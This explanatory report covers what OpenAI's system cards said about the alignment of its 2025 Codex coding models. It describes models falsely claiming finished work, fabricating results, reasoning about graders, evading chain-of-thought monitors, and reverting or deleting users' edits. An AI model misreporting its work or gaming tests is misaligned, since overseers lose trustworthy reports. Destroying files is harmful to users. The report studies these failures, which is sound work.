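# What OpenAI reported about the alignment of its 2025 Codex models

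## The Codex models and the safety documents published with them

Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, a program that uses a language model to open and change a software project's files and run commands. OpenAI launched it in May 2025 and in the following months released several models trained further for this work. With some of them, OpenAI published safety documents reporting how the models behaved when they could not finish a task, when a command put a user's files at risk, when someone asked for malicious software, and when a file contained planted instructions. Three of these documents cover codex-1 (May 2025), GPT-5-Codex (September 2025) and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025).

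The Codex names are easy to confuse. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *GPT‑5-Codex and upgrades to Codex*, advised readers to treat "Codex" as OpenAI's brand for a family of coding models and tools. OpenAI makes a Codex model by further training one of its general models, called the parent model, for use in the Codex product.

### One task, from request to proposed change

OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025), the launch post, reproduces a real request. A function in astropy, a Python library for astronomers, gave the wrong answer when its inputs were nested inside one another, and the request asks the agent to fix it. A developer with such a bug opens Codex from the ChatGPT sidebar, pastes in the description and clicks "Code". (Another button, "Ask", is for questions that need no change to the files.)

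Codex then starts a container, a temporary and isolated computing environment on OpenAI's servers, and copies the project's repository (its files and their recorded history) into it. The container has a network connection during setup so that it can fetch the code and install the other software the project depends on. OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) describes the original design, in which the connection closes after setup, before the model takes control.

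The model reads files, edits them and runs commands. Many of the commands are tests, which check whether the code does what it should. Others are linters and type checkers, which look for likely errors without running the code. If a test fails, the model can read the error, edit the code and rerun the test. Developers can leave instructions for the agent in a text file called AGENTS.md. OpenAI also places standing instructions, called a system message, before a user's request. The system message for codex-1 requires the model to run every check listed in AGENTS.md, even if it has changed only documentation. In May 2025 a task usually took between 1 and 30 minutes.

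When the model has finished, it commits (records) its changes in the container's copy of the repository and writes a summary that cites the files it changed and the terminal output it relied on. The developer sees a log of the model's actions and a diff, which shows line by line what the model removed and added. The developer's own copy of the repository is still unchanged. The developer can ask for revisions, copy the diff to a local machine, or open a pull request (PR), a formal proposal to merge the change into the project, on the code-hosting site GitHub.

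The developer gets a code change and the model's account of how it made the change. The diff shows the code, but the developer learns whether the tests ran, and what they returned, from the account and the log behind it. At launch, OpenAI told users that it remained essential to review all of the agent's code by hand.

### How OpenAI trained the models

OpenAI trained codex-1 with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring procedure rates each attempt, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A rollout is one complete attempt, with all its steps. The term also applies to attempts made during testing. For example, OpenAI ran 16 rollouts for each exercise in one set of hacking exercises for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

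OpenAI trained codex-1 on real coding tasks in a variety of environments. It wanted the model to write code close to human style and to what people prefer in a pull request, follow instructions precisely, and run tests repeatedly until they passed. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) describes GPT-5-Codex in almost the same words. Neither this addendum nor the one for codex-1 explains how OpenAI scored the models' work or how it weighed style against passing tests.

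OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) is less specific about how the third model was trained. It lists the kinds of task used (creating pull requests, reviewing code, building web interfaces, answering questions) and describes the training as similar to that of earlier models, but it does not repeat the three aims. A later passage mentions rollouts during RL, so OpenAI kept the method, and probably the aims too.

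A model rewarded for passing tests can also gain reward by taking a shortcut that makes them pass or by falsely reporting success. A model that has learned to keep going until the tests pass may run a risky command instead of pausing for confirmation.

### What the three documents contain

A system card is the safety document that a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests, results and safeguards. It covers the model as it was at launch, a limit OpenAI acknowledged in a statement quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*. This limit matters for Codex because OpenAI planned to keep changing the models after release. In a note dated 23 September 2025 in *Memperkenalkan upgrade pada Codex*, the Indonesian edition of its September announcement, OpenAI promised regular updates to the model behind the name GPT-5-Codex. A score from 15 September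 may therefore not hold for the model running under that name in November.

An addendum extends an earlier card to a variant of the model, so it can be short. The codex-1 addendum relies heavily on the card for o3, the parent model. OpenAI reported no new tests of codex-1 under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to judge whether a model has capabilities that could lead to severe harm, for instance in biology or cyberattacks. It referred readers to the o3 card and argued that the extra training had not much changed what the model could do, citing similar results on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. A coding benchmark is weak evidence about biology, though it would be odd if training on code had greatly increased the model's abilities there.

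| Date (2025) | Document | Model | Parent model | Length | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May | Addendum to the o3 and o4-mini system card | codex-1 | o3 | 8 pages | Refusal of forbidden content, beside o3; malicious software; coding mistakes; false completion claims; prompt injection |
| 15 September | Addendum to the GPT-5 system card | GPT-5-Codex | GPT-5 | 7 pages | Refusal of forbidden content, beside GPT-5 and o3; malicious software; prompt injection; sandbox and network settings |
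| 18 November | Full system card | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Not named; GPT-5.1 is the main comparison | 26 numbered pages | Refusal of forbidden content, beside GPT-5.1; malicious software; prompt injection; destructive actions; sandbox and network settings; tests of dangerous capabilities; outside evaluations |

The three documents do not all test the same behaviours, so a reader cannot follow each behaviour from spring to autumn. Of the tests specific to coding, only those on malicious software and prompt injection (instructions planted in text that the model reads while working) appear in all three. The test for false completion claims, in which a model says it did work it had not done, appears only in the May document. OpenAI measured destructive actions, such as deleting or reverting a user's work, only in November.

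The November card is longer, but it doesn't have much more about conduct in everyday coding. The coding-specific tests take up about three pages, and from page 9 onward the card covers dangerous capabilities and evaluations by outside organisations.

It is also unclear which model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is based on. OpenAI had called codex-1 a version of o3 and, in September, GPT-5-Codex a version of GPT-5. Even "a version of" is vague. Willison first described GPT-5-Codex as a fine-tune, meaning a finished model with some further training, but withdrew the word because OpenAI had not used it. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI wrote only that the model is built on "an update to our foundational reasoning model", without naming it. The update could be GPT-5.1 or a newer model that OpenAI had not released on its own.

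The card's tables compare GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with GPT-5.1, but nothing in the card clearly identifies GPT-5.1 as its parent. This makes it harder to attribute a difference in their scores to the Codex training. If codex-1 and o3 score differently on the same test, that training is a likely explanation, along with chance, but a difference between GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.1 could equally come from the unnamed update on which Codex-Max was built.

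### The other releases of 2025

OpenAI released a smaller model, codex-mini-latest, on the same day as codex-1. It is a version of o4-mini for Codex CLI, which runs Codex in a terminal on the user's machine. OpenAI released another small model, GPT-5-Codex-Mini, around the time of GPT-5.1. According to OpenAI's announcement, as quoted by Botcrawl, this model would allow roughly four times as much usage but be slightly less capable.

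GPT-5.1-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini followed on 13 November, when GitHub (2025) announced a preview of both in its coding assistant, Copilot. Six days later, OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) announced that the Max model was replacing GPT-5.1-Codex as the default in Codex. GPT-5.2-Codex, the last Codex model of the year, followed on 18 December, and OpenAI returned to the earlier format of a system card addendum. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* (2025) describes the model as a version of GPT-5.2.

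OpenAI does not appear to have published a system card or an addendum for GPT-5.1-Codex or GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. This is hard to confirm because *Deployment safety*, OpenAI's web page for such documents, listed only the newest ones in November 2026. GPT-5.1-Codex appears in the card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max only as a comparison. OpenAI reports GPT-5.1-Codex's result on destructive actions there but omits the model from the tables on malicious software and prompt injection, which compare the Max model with GPT-5-Codex and codex-1.

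The safety documents also give no scores for the older small Codex models. The May addendum extends a card that covers o4-mini, but it reports scores only for codex-1 and o3. GPT-5-Codex-Mini came out too late for the September addendum and is not included in the November tables. A smaller model may behave differently from a larger one in the same family, so applying the published scores to the small Codex models is guesswork.

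### The sandbox, and what it can protect

Codex runs its commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks the agent can reach. In the cloud, the sandbox is a container that holds the connected repository and whatever the user installed during setup. The agent cannot reach the user's computer. Network access is off by default, but OpenAI has let users switch it on since June 2025.

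When Codex runs on a user's own machine instead of a separate computer, it relies on the operating system to restrict the agent. In the September addendum, OpenAI lists Seatbelt policies for macOS and, for Linux, a combination of seccomp and Landlock, two kernel features that restrict what a running program may do. By November, Windows users could choose between an experimental Windows sandbox and the Linux one, run through a compatibility layer. By default on each system, the agent has no network access and can edit files only inside the current workspace, normally the project folder. If a command will not run under these limits, the user can approve running it outside the sandbox with full access.

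The local sandbox does not protect the files in the project folder. If Codex mistakenly deletes a file on a developer's laptop, the developer may lose changes that exist nowhere else, whereas in the cloud it would delete only a copy. In the May addendum, OpenAI described such a loss as something that could happen if Codex ran on a user's computer. Four months later, it released GPT-5-Codex for use both in the cloud and on users' computers.

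OpenAI separates "model-level" from "product-level" mitigations, and the scores in these documents are hard to interpret without that distinction. Suppose a file in a repository contains a planted instruction to send the code to an outside address. If the model ignores the instruction, the protection is at the model level. A model that obeys may still be unable to send the code because its container has no network connection, which is a product-level protection. The user is unharmed in either case, but the obedient model would leak the code as soon as someone gave it network access.

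OpenAI listed codex-1's safeguards separately for each risk. For ordinary coding mistakes, it listed only product protections: the sandbox and the user's review of the diff. For false claims of completion, it listed safety training and the user's review. A sandbox can't prevent these claims, because the model can write a false summary without network access or forbidden files. If the training fails, the only listed safeguard left is the user's review of the log.

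That safeguard has become harder to rely on as tasks have grown longer. The typical limit at launch was half an hour. By September, as Willison noted, OpenAI was reporting runs of seven hours. OpenAI says GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has worked for more than 24 hours in internal tests, condensing its history whenever it nears the limit of text it can process at once. In the same post, the company urges developers to review the agent's work before deploying it, and says this matters more as tasks lengthen.

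The protections built into the Codex product also don't carry over when its models are used elsewhere. A developer who calls GPT-5-Codex through OpenAI's API, or picks GPT-5.1-Codex in GitHub Copilot, gets the model's trained behaviour and whatever sandbox the other tool provides. OpenAI recommends its Codex models only for coding work in Codex or similar environments.

Codex has since moved to other models. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Codex Models* listed GPT-5.5, a model for research and office work as well as code, among its recommended models. By November 2026, Codex users could choose GPT-6.2 Astra or the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*. Selected security teams can also use a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, through Codex, according to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*.

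## False claims of finished work

In early testing, OpenAI gave Codex software tasks that were extremely difficult or impossible, such as modifying code that did not exist. OpenAI reported in the May addendum that Codex "would often falsely claim" to have done the work instead of disclosing that it could not. OpenAI gave no figure for how often this happened, but warned that users could wrongly believe the agent had edited, built or deployed code.

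Impossible requests come up in ordinary work. A developer mistypes a file name, connects the wrong repository, or asks for a change to a function that a colleague has deleted. An agent without a network connection can't download a missing library. In each case, the useful answer is a short note on what is missing. A false claim of completion is in one respect worse than a bug, because it gives the reviewer a reason not to check the diff, where they may spot a bug.

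OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published three months later, connects this kind of behaviour to reinforcement learning, in which a model can learn to trick a fallible grader even when its reasoning shows it is unsure. In the same passage, OpenAI acknowledges that o3, the parent of codex-1, sometimes misreported its actions, claimed to have completed tasks it had not, or invented past experiences. Codex-1 therefore probably inherited at least part of the problem.

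Suppose, for illustration, that the scorer accepts one in five false reports of success and gives each of those one point, while rejected reports and honest admissions of failure get nothing. False reports then average 0.2 points, so training will strengthen them even though the scorer rejects most of them.

### How OpenAI trained codex-1 to admit failure

OpenAI changed both the tasks and the scoring. It altered real computing environments to create difficult conditions, which it calls environment perturbations. It also generated synthetic environments that imitate the constraints of real coding work. Its examples are a task that needs key files missing from the container and a task that assumes a different repository from the one in the container.

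During reinforcement learning, OpenAI penalised the model for results inconsistent with its actions and rewarded it for correctly acknowledging missing resources, limits of the environment and areas of uncertainty. If the invented example above took away one point for every false report the scorer catches and gave half a point for a correct admission, false reports would average minus 0.6 points and admissions plus 0.5, so training would favour admissions instead. OpenAI has not published the actual sizes of its penalties and rewards.

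Planting the obstacle on purpose also makes scoring easier. On an ordinary task, a scorer who reads "I could not do this" has to work out whether the task was impossible or the model gave up too soon. If the people who built the exercise deleted the file, they know in advance that the task can't be done.

In a made-up exercise of this kind, a model is asked to fix a sales tax rounding error in tax.py, a file in a shop's billing software, and run the tests. Before the model starts, the designers remove tax.py and its tests from the container. The model searches for the file, then searches the rest of the project for the word "tax", and finds nothing either time.

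The model could now write a new tax.py containing a plausible rounding function, write and run a test for that function, and report that it has corrected the rounding and that the tests pass. There is now a tax.py, and a test did pass, but the model has corrected nothing. Its log shows that it created a file and edited no existing one, so the report is inconsistent with its actions and receives the penalty. The model earns the reward if it instead reports that tax.py is missing, lists the places it searched, and asks whether this is the right repository.

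In a middle case, the model might write the new file and say so, adding that it could not compare its version with the original. That report is honest, and many developers would find it useful. It is unclear from what OpenAI published whether it counts as an admission that the model could not complete the task.

### From 0.15 to 0.85

OpenAI measured the effect of the training with a synthetic dataset of unexpected container or code states. The share of samples in which the agent correctly said it couldn't complete the task rose from 15% before training to 85% after.

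OpenAI does not give the number of samples, but the improvement is large enough that it would be hard to explain by chance even if the test was small. With only 20 samples, the agent would have gone from 3 correct admissions before training to 17 after, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two scores (roughly 0.03 to 0.38 and 0.62 to 0.97) would not overlap.

The size of the remaining problem is much less certain. Taken at face value, the result means the trained model still did not report failure on 15 of every 100 impossible tasks. If the result came from 20 samples, the true figure could be from about 3 to 38 in 100. With 1,000 samples, it would be between about 13 and 17. The difference matters to a developer deciding how closely to check the agent's reports.

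OpenAI also did not separate the different kinds of outcome within those failures. The score counts only correct admissions, so in a failure the model may have claimed success, or it may have described its work vaguely and left the user to guess.

Another problem is that the test resembled the training. OpenAI trained the model on missing files and mismatched repositories, partly in synthetic environments, and then tested it on synthetic samples of unexpected container or code states. It did not say whether the test included any types of obstacle that had been kept out of training. A model could learn to check for missing files, and score well, without reporting more honestly when it skipped a test or only half fixed a bug. Real tasks often fail in less obvious ways, such as when every file is present but the model cannot find the fault.

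The baseline is uncertain too. Elsewhere in the May addendum, OpenAI's tables have a column for o3, but here the column is headed "Before Training". This may refer to o3 or to an intermediate version that had already received some training on coding tasks. If it was an intermediate version, the earlier training could have made the model less honest, and o3 might have scored above 0.15. The result therefore shows the effect of the honesty training, but not whether codex-1 was more honest than o3.

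The score also doesn't measure the opposite error, giving up on tasks the model could have done. If every task in the set was impossible, as the description implies, a model that answered "I could not do this" to any request would score a perfect 1. The test needs to be paired with a count of how often the model wrongly gives up, but OpenAI published none. Codex-1's SWE-bench results, which were similar to o3's, offer some indirect reassurance, because a model that had learned to give up easily would probably have done worse.

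The 0.85 figure applies only to impossible tasks, so it does not mean that 85% of all Codex's reports were true. If one request in 50 were impossible in this way, a 15% failure rate would mean that Codex failed to admit it in about 3 of every 1,000 requests. OpenAI has not published how many requests are impossible, so how often users met the problem is unknown.

### Checking a report against the log

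Users can check for false claims that remain after training by reading the log, the diff and the citations in the agent's summary. Each citation links to a file the agent changed or a terminal command it ran.

In the tax example, suppose the agent writes in its summary that it corrected the rounding and all tests pass. The user can follow the citation to the terminal output to check. If the project has 400 tests and the output shows one passing, the agent either ran a single test or lost the others. If the output shows an error, the claim is false. If there is no citation, the user can search the full log for a test run. The diff also shows tax.py as a new file, although the user asked for a correction to an existing one.

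Users can check the model's summary against the terminal output it cites because that output comes from the commands themselves. The model chooses which output to cite, but it doesn't write the output the way it writes the summary.

But the record shows only that a command ran and what it printed, which is not always enough to establish that the work is right. In the example, the test did pass, but the model wrote it to fit its own new function, and the user has to read the test to discover that. Citations also help little with omissions, because a step left out of the summary has no citation. OpenAI published no figures on how often the cited output supports the statement beside it, or how often users open the citations.

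### No score for the later Codex models

In May, OpenAI expected "continuous improvements" as it invested further in the new training. The next two Codex documents contain no score that would show whether those improvements occurred.

In the September addendum, OpenAI compared GPT-5-Codex with codex-1 on malicious software and prompt injection, but not on unexpected container states, though that comparison would have fitted there too. In the November card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, had found elevated rates of falsified task completion in specific tasks, but OpenAI reported no measurement of its own.

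OpenAI may have continued the training without publishing the results. It may also have considered the subject covered by the GPT-5 system card, since GPT-5 had received its own honesty training before OpenAI made GPT-5-Codex from it. But the further reinforcement learning on coding tasks could have weakened that honesty, and OpenAI did not report whether it did.

There is even less reason to apply GPT-5's results to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In 2026, OpenAI expanded its deception tests for a later model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, to include two behaviours its research had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking: requesting unnecessary confirmations, and using a calculator tool to avoid citations. Neither is a false completion claim, but they show that new forms of deception can appear in a successor to a model trained for honesty.

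### OpenAI's deception tests of o3 and GPT-5

OpenAI published much more about honesty for GPT-5 than for any of the Codex models. GPT-5 is a system of several models, and the figures here are for gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model that succeeded o3. OpenAI defines deception as an answer to the user that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. This includes false claims of finished work, but also other behavior, such as hiding uncertainty.

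OpenAI took much the same approach with GPT-5 as with codex-1. It gave the model tasks that were partly or entirely infeasible and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. It chose settings in which earlier reasoning models had done especially badly. In the coding tasks, the model faced an obstacle it could not remove, such as missing network or hardware access, or a job too large to finish. In other tasks, OpenAI disabled a tool the model needed or made it return error codes. It also removed essential material from requests, for example by asking about an image that was not there.

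The tests used similar settings, along with AbstentionBench, an existing benchmark of questions that are ill-posed or have no answer.

| Test | Difficulty for the model | Measure | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding deception | An obstacle that prevents completion | Share of deceptive responses (lower is better) | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Browsing with broken tools | Tools disabled or returning errors | Share of deceptive responses (lower is better) | 0.61 | 0.11 |
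| CharXiv without images | Questions about images that OpenAI had removed | Share of deceptive responses (lower is better) | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| AbstentionBench | Questions with no proper answer | Recall: roughly, the share on which the model rightly held back (higher is better) | 0.44 | 0.53 |

GPT-5 did better than o3 on all four tests. OpenAI also broke down the coding results by type of obstacle, and GPT-5 was less deceptive than o3 on 10 of the 11 types. This is better evidence than the single pair of numbers for codex-1, because OpenAI named the earlier model and tested several kinds of failure. GPT-5 still gave a deceptive response in about one in six of the coding tasks, which are the most similar to Codex's own work.

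The gains were largest where the test resembled the training. Deceptive responses fell by a factor of almost ten on the missing images and more than five on the broken tools. On AbstentionBench, which OpenAI did not build, the score rose only from 0.44 to 0.53. That benchmark may be harder, and declining to answer a badly framed question is a different skill from reporting a failed task. But this pattern would be expected if honesty training carries over only partly to new situations. That is a reason for caution about codex-1's score of 0.85, which is not accompanied by a result from an outside benchmark.

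OpenAI also looked for deception in conversations representative of real traffic, using an automated monitor that read the models' chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). The monitor flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and about 2.1% of responses from a near-final version of GPT-5. This drop of a little more than half was smaller than the drop in any of the three tests with planted obstacles.

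On an internal dataset, OpenAI estimated that 81% of the responses the monitor flagged were deceptive and that it caught 84% of the deceptive responses. The 81% figure depends on how common deception was in the dataset. If deception was rarer in real traffic, a larger share of the flags there would be false alarms. OpenAI also described some of the flagged cases as relatively minor. In the one category where GPT-5 did worse than o3, GPT-5 decided not to cite sources although its instructions required them, often when it had no relevant source to cite.

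#### Hallucination is a different problem

A month before releasing codex-1, OpenAI (2025) published a system card for o3 with results on hallucination, in which a model states something false as fact. Techzine reported that on PersonQA, a set of questions about people, o3 hallucinated 33% of the time, compared with 16% for the older o1 and 48% for the smaller o4-mini. OpenAI observed that o3 tended to make more claims overall than o1, and so made more correct claims and more false ones. It said it needed more research to understand why.

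OpenAI describes SimpleQA as a set of four thousand fact-seeking questions with short answers. Without web access, o3 answered 54% correctly and hallucinated on 46%, so it hardly ever declined to answer. GPT-5 answered 55% correctly and hallucinated on 40%, which leaves about 5% unanswered.

Getting a fact about a stranger wrong is a different failure from misreporting one's own work. When o3 gives a wrong birthplace, the correct one may not be in the material available to it, whereas a coding agent's own log shows whether it ran the tests. The results suggest that the rates of these two failures can change independently. GPT-5 hallucinated only slightly less than o3 on SimpleQA, but its deceptive responses on coding tasks fell by almost two-thirds. A hallucination score for o3 is therefore a poor guide to how often codex-1 would claim work it had not done.

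The smaller models also show that a model can decline many more questions and still answer almost as many correctly. On SimpleQA, o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and hallucinated on 75%. The small GPT-5 reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined about half the questions, answered 22% correctly and hallucinated on 26%. OpenAI gave no such comparison for codex-1. It reported the gain in honest admissions but not whether the model did worse on solvable tasks.

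#### Why the scores cannot be set side by side

Codex-1's failure rate of 0.15 (1 minus its score of 0.85) and GPT-5's 0.17 on coding deception don't show that the two models were about equally honest, because the tests counted different things. For codex-1, OpenAI counted responses that correctly admitted defeat, while for GPT-5 it counted responses that a grader classed as deceptive. A vague answer that neither admits failure nor claims success would count against codex-1 but might not count against GPT-5.

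The tasks also differed. Codex-1 faced missing files and wrong repositories, while GPT-5's coding obstacles included missing hardware and impossibly large jobs. The same conversion gives baseline failure rates of 0.85 for codex-1 before training and 0.47 for o3 on the later coding test. Either codex-1 before training was much less honest than o3, or the two tests differ too much to compare. The published figures do not show which explanation is right.

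The definition of deception can greatly change a model's score. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports a 57% rate of covert actions on an impossible coding task. After Apollo adopted a stricter definition of deception for that task, the rate was 2.1%.

### False completion claims in 2026

OpenAI kept measuring the behaviour in its general models and has since published more detail. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, covers GPT-5.6 Sol, then its new flagship model. The card is relevant to Codex because, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an update published on 6 August, Codex still used this July release after ChatGPT had moved to a newer one.

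OpenAI forecast the new model's behavior in ChatGPT using a method it calls deployment simulation. It had the model write a new final response to past conversations with GPT-5.5, then used an automated judge to label the results. In simulation, the new model misrepresented whether it had completed its work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5 did. This method avoids the artificial obstacles of the earlier tests because the requests come from real users.

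The size of the improvement is uncertain. When OpenAI compared simulated with actual rates for GPT-5.5, the typical error was a factor of 1.5, about as large as the improvement. Comparing one simulation with another should cancel some of that error. OpenAI also tested many behaviours at a lenient significance level without correcting for their number, which raises the chance that an apparent change is noise.

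In similar simulations of its own staff's use of coding agents, however, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to. This doesn't show that false completion claims increased, because the category includes other behaviour and OpenAI considers overclaiming success usually a low-severity fault. The card gives no separate rate for false completion claims in coding. OpenAI did report seeing the model cheat on tasks and fabricate research results, but said that the absolute rates of misaligned behaviour remained low.

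One case from OpenAI's internal monitoring resembles the problem of May 2025. GPT-5.6 Sol updated a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified. According to the monitor's summary, the model knew that this had not happened. When someone challenged the claim, the model found that the script assigned the known target value and that the integral cited in support never produced the result. A log could have shown the script running without error and outputting the expected number, so a reviewer would have had to read the script to see that it did not calculate that number.

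OpenAI's other safeguard, reading the model's reasoning, also worked less well on impossible coding tasks. GPT-5.5's deception was easy to catch because it often wrote in its reasoning that it would answer as though it had applied the changes. In the missed cases that OpenAI reviewed, GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that its tools were unavailable but treated the failure as temporary, considered speculative workarounds, or planned to disclose it. Its final response might then present unverified work as completed, which a monitor that sees only the reasoning would miss.

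This complicates the forecast for ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote that it identifies misaligned behaviour in that traffic by judging the model's chain of thought. If the judge depends heavily on what the model writes there, part of the 30% decline could come from misrepresentation becoming harder to detect. OpenAI does not say how much.

GPT-5.6 Sol also reasoned about how it would be graded, which OpenAI calls metagaming. It did this significantly more often in some tests than in the simulated everyday use, particularly when OpenAI tested its honesty with impossible coding tasks. A model that recognises a missing file as a test may admit failure because it expects a grader to reward the admission, but behave differently when a real user has mistyped a file name. OpenAI published no such measurement for codex-1, so there is no way to tell whether metagaming contributed to its 0.85.

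## Deleting or overwriting the user's work

If a coding agent deletes an afternoon's edits, the developer may be unable to recover them, whereas a developer who catches a false claim of completion can run the task again. In the November card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI attributed this risk to the same tools that make an agent useful. The agent can change the file system and Git, the program that records a project's history, without supervision.

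### How a routine request can erase files

OpenAI's two examples of risky requests are "clean the folder" and "reset the branch". Both sound harmless but are ambiguous. A developer who asks an agent to clean a folder may want to delete only the temporary files left by the last build. The agent might instead delete everything Git doesn't track, including a settings file that exists only on that machine. A branch is a separate line of work in a project's history, and "reset" could mean undoing the last commit but keeping the edits, or discarding them too.

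OpenAI lists four commands that such requests can set off.

| Command | What it does | What the user can lose |
|---|---|---|
| `rm -rf` | Deletes a folder and everything in it, without asking for confirmation or using the Trash | Any file in the folder |
| `git clean -xfd` | Deletes files and folders that Git does not track, even those the developer told Git to ignore | New files, local settings |
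| `git reset --hard` | Returns the tracked files to a recorded version | Every edit since the last commit |
| `git push --force` | Replaces a branch's history on a shared server with the local version | Commits that colleagues had added |

All four have ordinary uses, so a model that refused to run them would be a poor programming assistant. Git can usually recover commits after a hard reset, and colleagues often still have their own copies of commits that a forced push removed. But Git has no record of uncommitted edits, and a hard reset usually destroys them for good. This puts the user's last few minutes or hours of work most at risk.

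### From the sandbox to a known problem

In May 2025, OpenAI relied on the sandbox and the user's review to limit accidental data loss, and did not measure such losses. The September addendum has no test of destructive actions either, although GPT-5-Codex could also run outside the cloud.

Two months later, OpenAI disclosed that Codex models had been more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across the user's edits during a rollout. OpenAI gave no rate and did not name the models. The comparison appears to be between rollouts with and without such edits, not between Codex models and their parent models.

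OpenAI did not explain the cause either, but it may be the way these models are trained. In RL on coding tasks, a model normally works alone in its container. If a file has changed unexpectedly, the most likely reason is the model's own earlier mistake. Reverting the change does no harm there, because the container holds nobody else's work, and it may help the tests pass. On a laptop where the developer is editing the same files, a model with this habit could erase the developer's changes.

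### Training with a simulated user

To discourage GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from deleting or overwriting the user's work, OpenAI had a "user model" make edits that conflicted with the agent's during RL, and rewarded the agent if it did not revert them at any point in the rollout. OpenAI has not described the user model further, so it could be a language model or a simple script.

In an invented example, the model has to rename a function from get_price to fetch_price throughout a shop's software. It changes the name in eight files and starts the tests. Meanwhile, the simulated user adds a holiday discount to one of those files, cart.py, in a line that calls get_price. A test fails because no function has that name anymore. The model inspects the file and finds a line it did not write.

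The quick fix is to restore cart.py to its last commit and redo the renaming there. The tests then pass, but the discount is gone. The user might not notice this from the diff, which compares the finished files with the last commit. The discount was never in that commit, so the diff doesn't show it as deleted.

This rollout would not earn the reward. The model could earn it by correcting the function's name in the user's new line, or by leaving the line alone and asking the user what to do.

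The model could also earn this reward by doing nothing. Presumably OpenAI combined it with a reward for finishing the task, since otherwise the model would learn to leave every file untouched. The balance between the two rewards matters a good deal, and OpenAI has not published it.

The training also addresses only one cause of data loss, which is overwriting someone else's edits. A model could learn to preserve unfamiliar lines in a file and still delete the wrong files because it misread an instruction like "clean the folder."

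### The scores for three Codex models

To check whether the training had worked, OpenAI built a test of how well a model preserves the user's changes and avoids destructive actions. GPT-5-Codex scored 0.66, GPT-5.1-Codex 0.70 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 0.75, where higher is better. If the score is the share of cases passed, GPT-5-Codex failed about a third of them and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max failed a quarter. OpenAI published GPT-5-Codex's score two months after it had released the model for use on developers' own machines.

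These failure rates do not show how often the models fail in everyday use, because OpenAI designed the test around a situation in which it already knew its models did badly, and it has not published how often users edit files while an agent is working on them. It is also unclear whether overwriting one line counts the same as deleting a whole folder, or whether a model fails for attempting a command that the sandbox blocks.

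OpenAI does not give the number of cases, which determines how much the gain of 0.09 means. Suppose there were 100 cases for each model. The standard error of the difference between two scores, which is the typical size of its chance variation, would be

√(0.66 × 0.34 / 100 + 0.75 × 0.25 / 100) ≈ 0.064

The gain is then about 1.4 standard errors. Two equally careful models would differ by at least that much about one time in six. With 1,000 cases per model, the standard error falls to about 0.020 and the gain is about 4.4 standard errors, far too much to put down to chance. By the usual yardstick of two standard errors, OpenAI would have needed about 200 cases per model. (The calculation treats the two sets of results as independent. If both models attempted the same cases, the comparison could be more sensitive.)

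Even if the gain is real, training with the simulated user may not have caused it, because these scores compare finished models that also differ in other ways, unlike the before-and-after scores for codex-1's honesty training. OpenAI describes the simulated user only in connection with the Max model. If GPT-5.1-Codex did not have this training, then 0.04 of the 0.09 gain came from something else, and the remaining 0.05 is less than one standard error with 100 cases.

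OpenAI did not score the parent models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, so the table cannot show whether the coding training made the Codex models more destructive or whether they inherited the tendency. The table also omits Codex-1.

### Later models and a harder test

OpenAI used the simulated user again for GPT-5.2-Codex in December 2025 and reported a score of 0.76. That is 0.01 higher than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's score. Even if each model had been tested on 1,000 cases, the gain would be only half a standard error, so it isn't evidence of progress.

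The score then rose to 0.88 with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. That gain would be about 2.2 standard errors even if the test had only 100 cases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the same training, along with new prompting in Codex CLI to make the model clarify conflicting edits with the user before it proceeds. OpenAI did not separate the effects of the training and the prompting. In July 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that it had tested and deployed earlier models with extra prompting to prevent overwriting, so some of the improvement may come from the prompt. A developer who runs the same model in another tool may not get that prompt.

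OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) introduced a harder test, in which several models had to undo their own changes after long rollouts while protecting a simulated user's work. OpenAI said it had trained its agents to do this because destructive actions can be especially common when an agent has to revert or clean up files in a workspace that users or other agents keep changing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) added results for GPT-5.5.

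| Model | Release | Destructive action avoidance | User work preserved (long rollouts) | Perfect reversion (long rollouts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | September 2025 | 0.66 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | November 2025 | 0.70 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 0.75 | – | – |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | December 2025 | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
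| GPT-5.4 Thinking | March 2026 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 0.90 (0.88 in the July card) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
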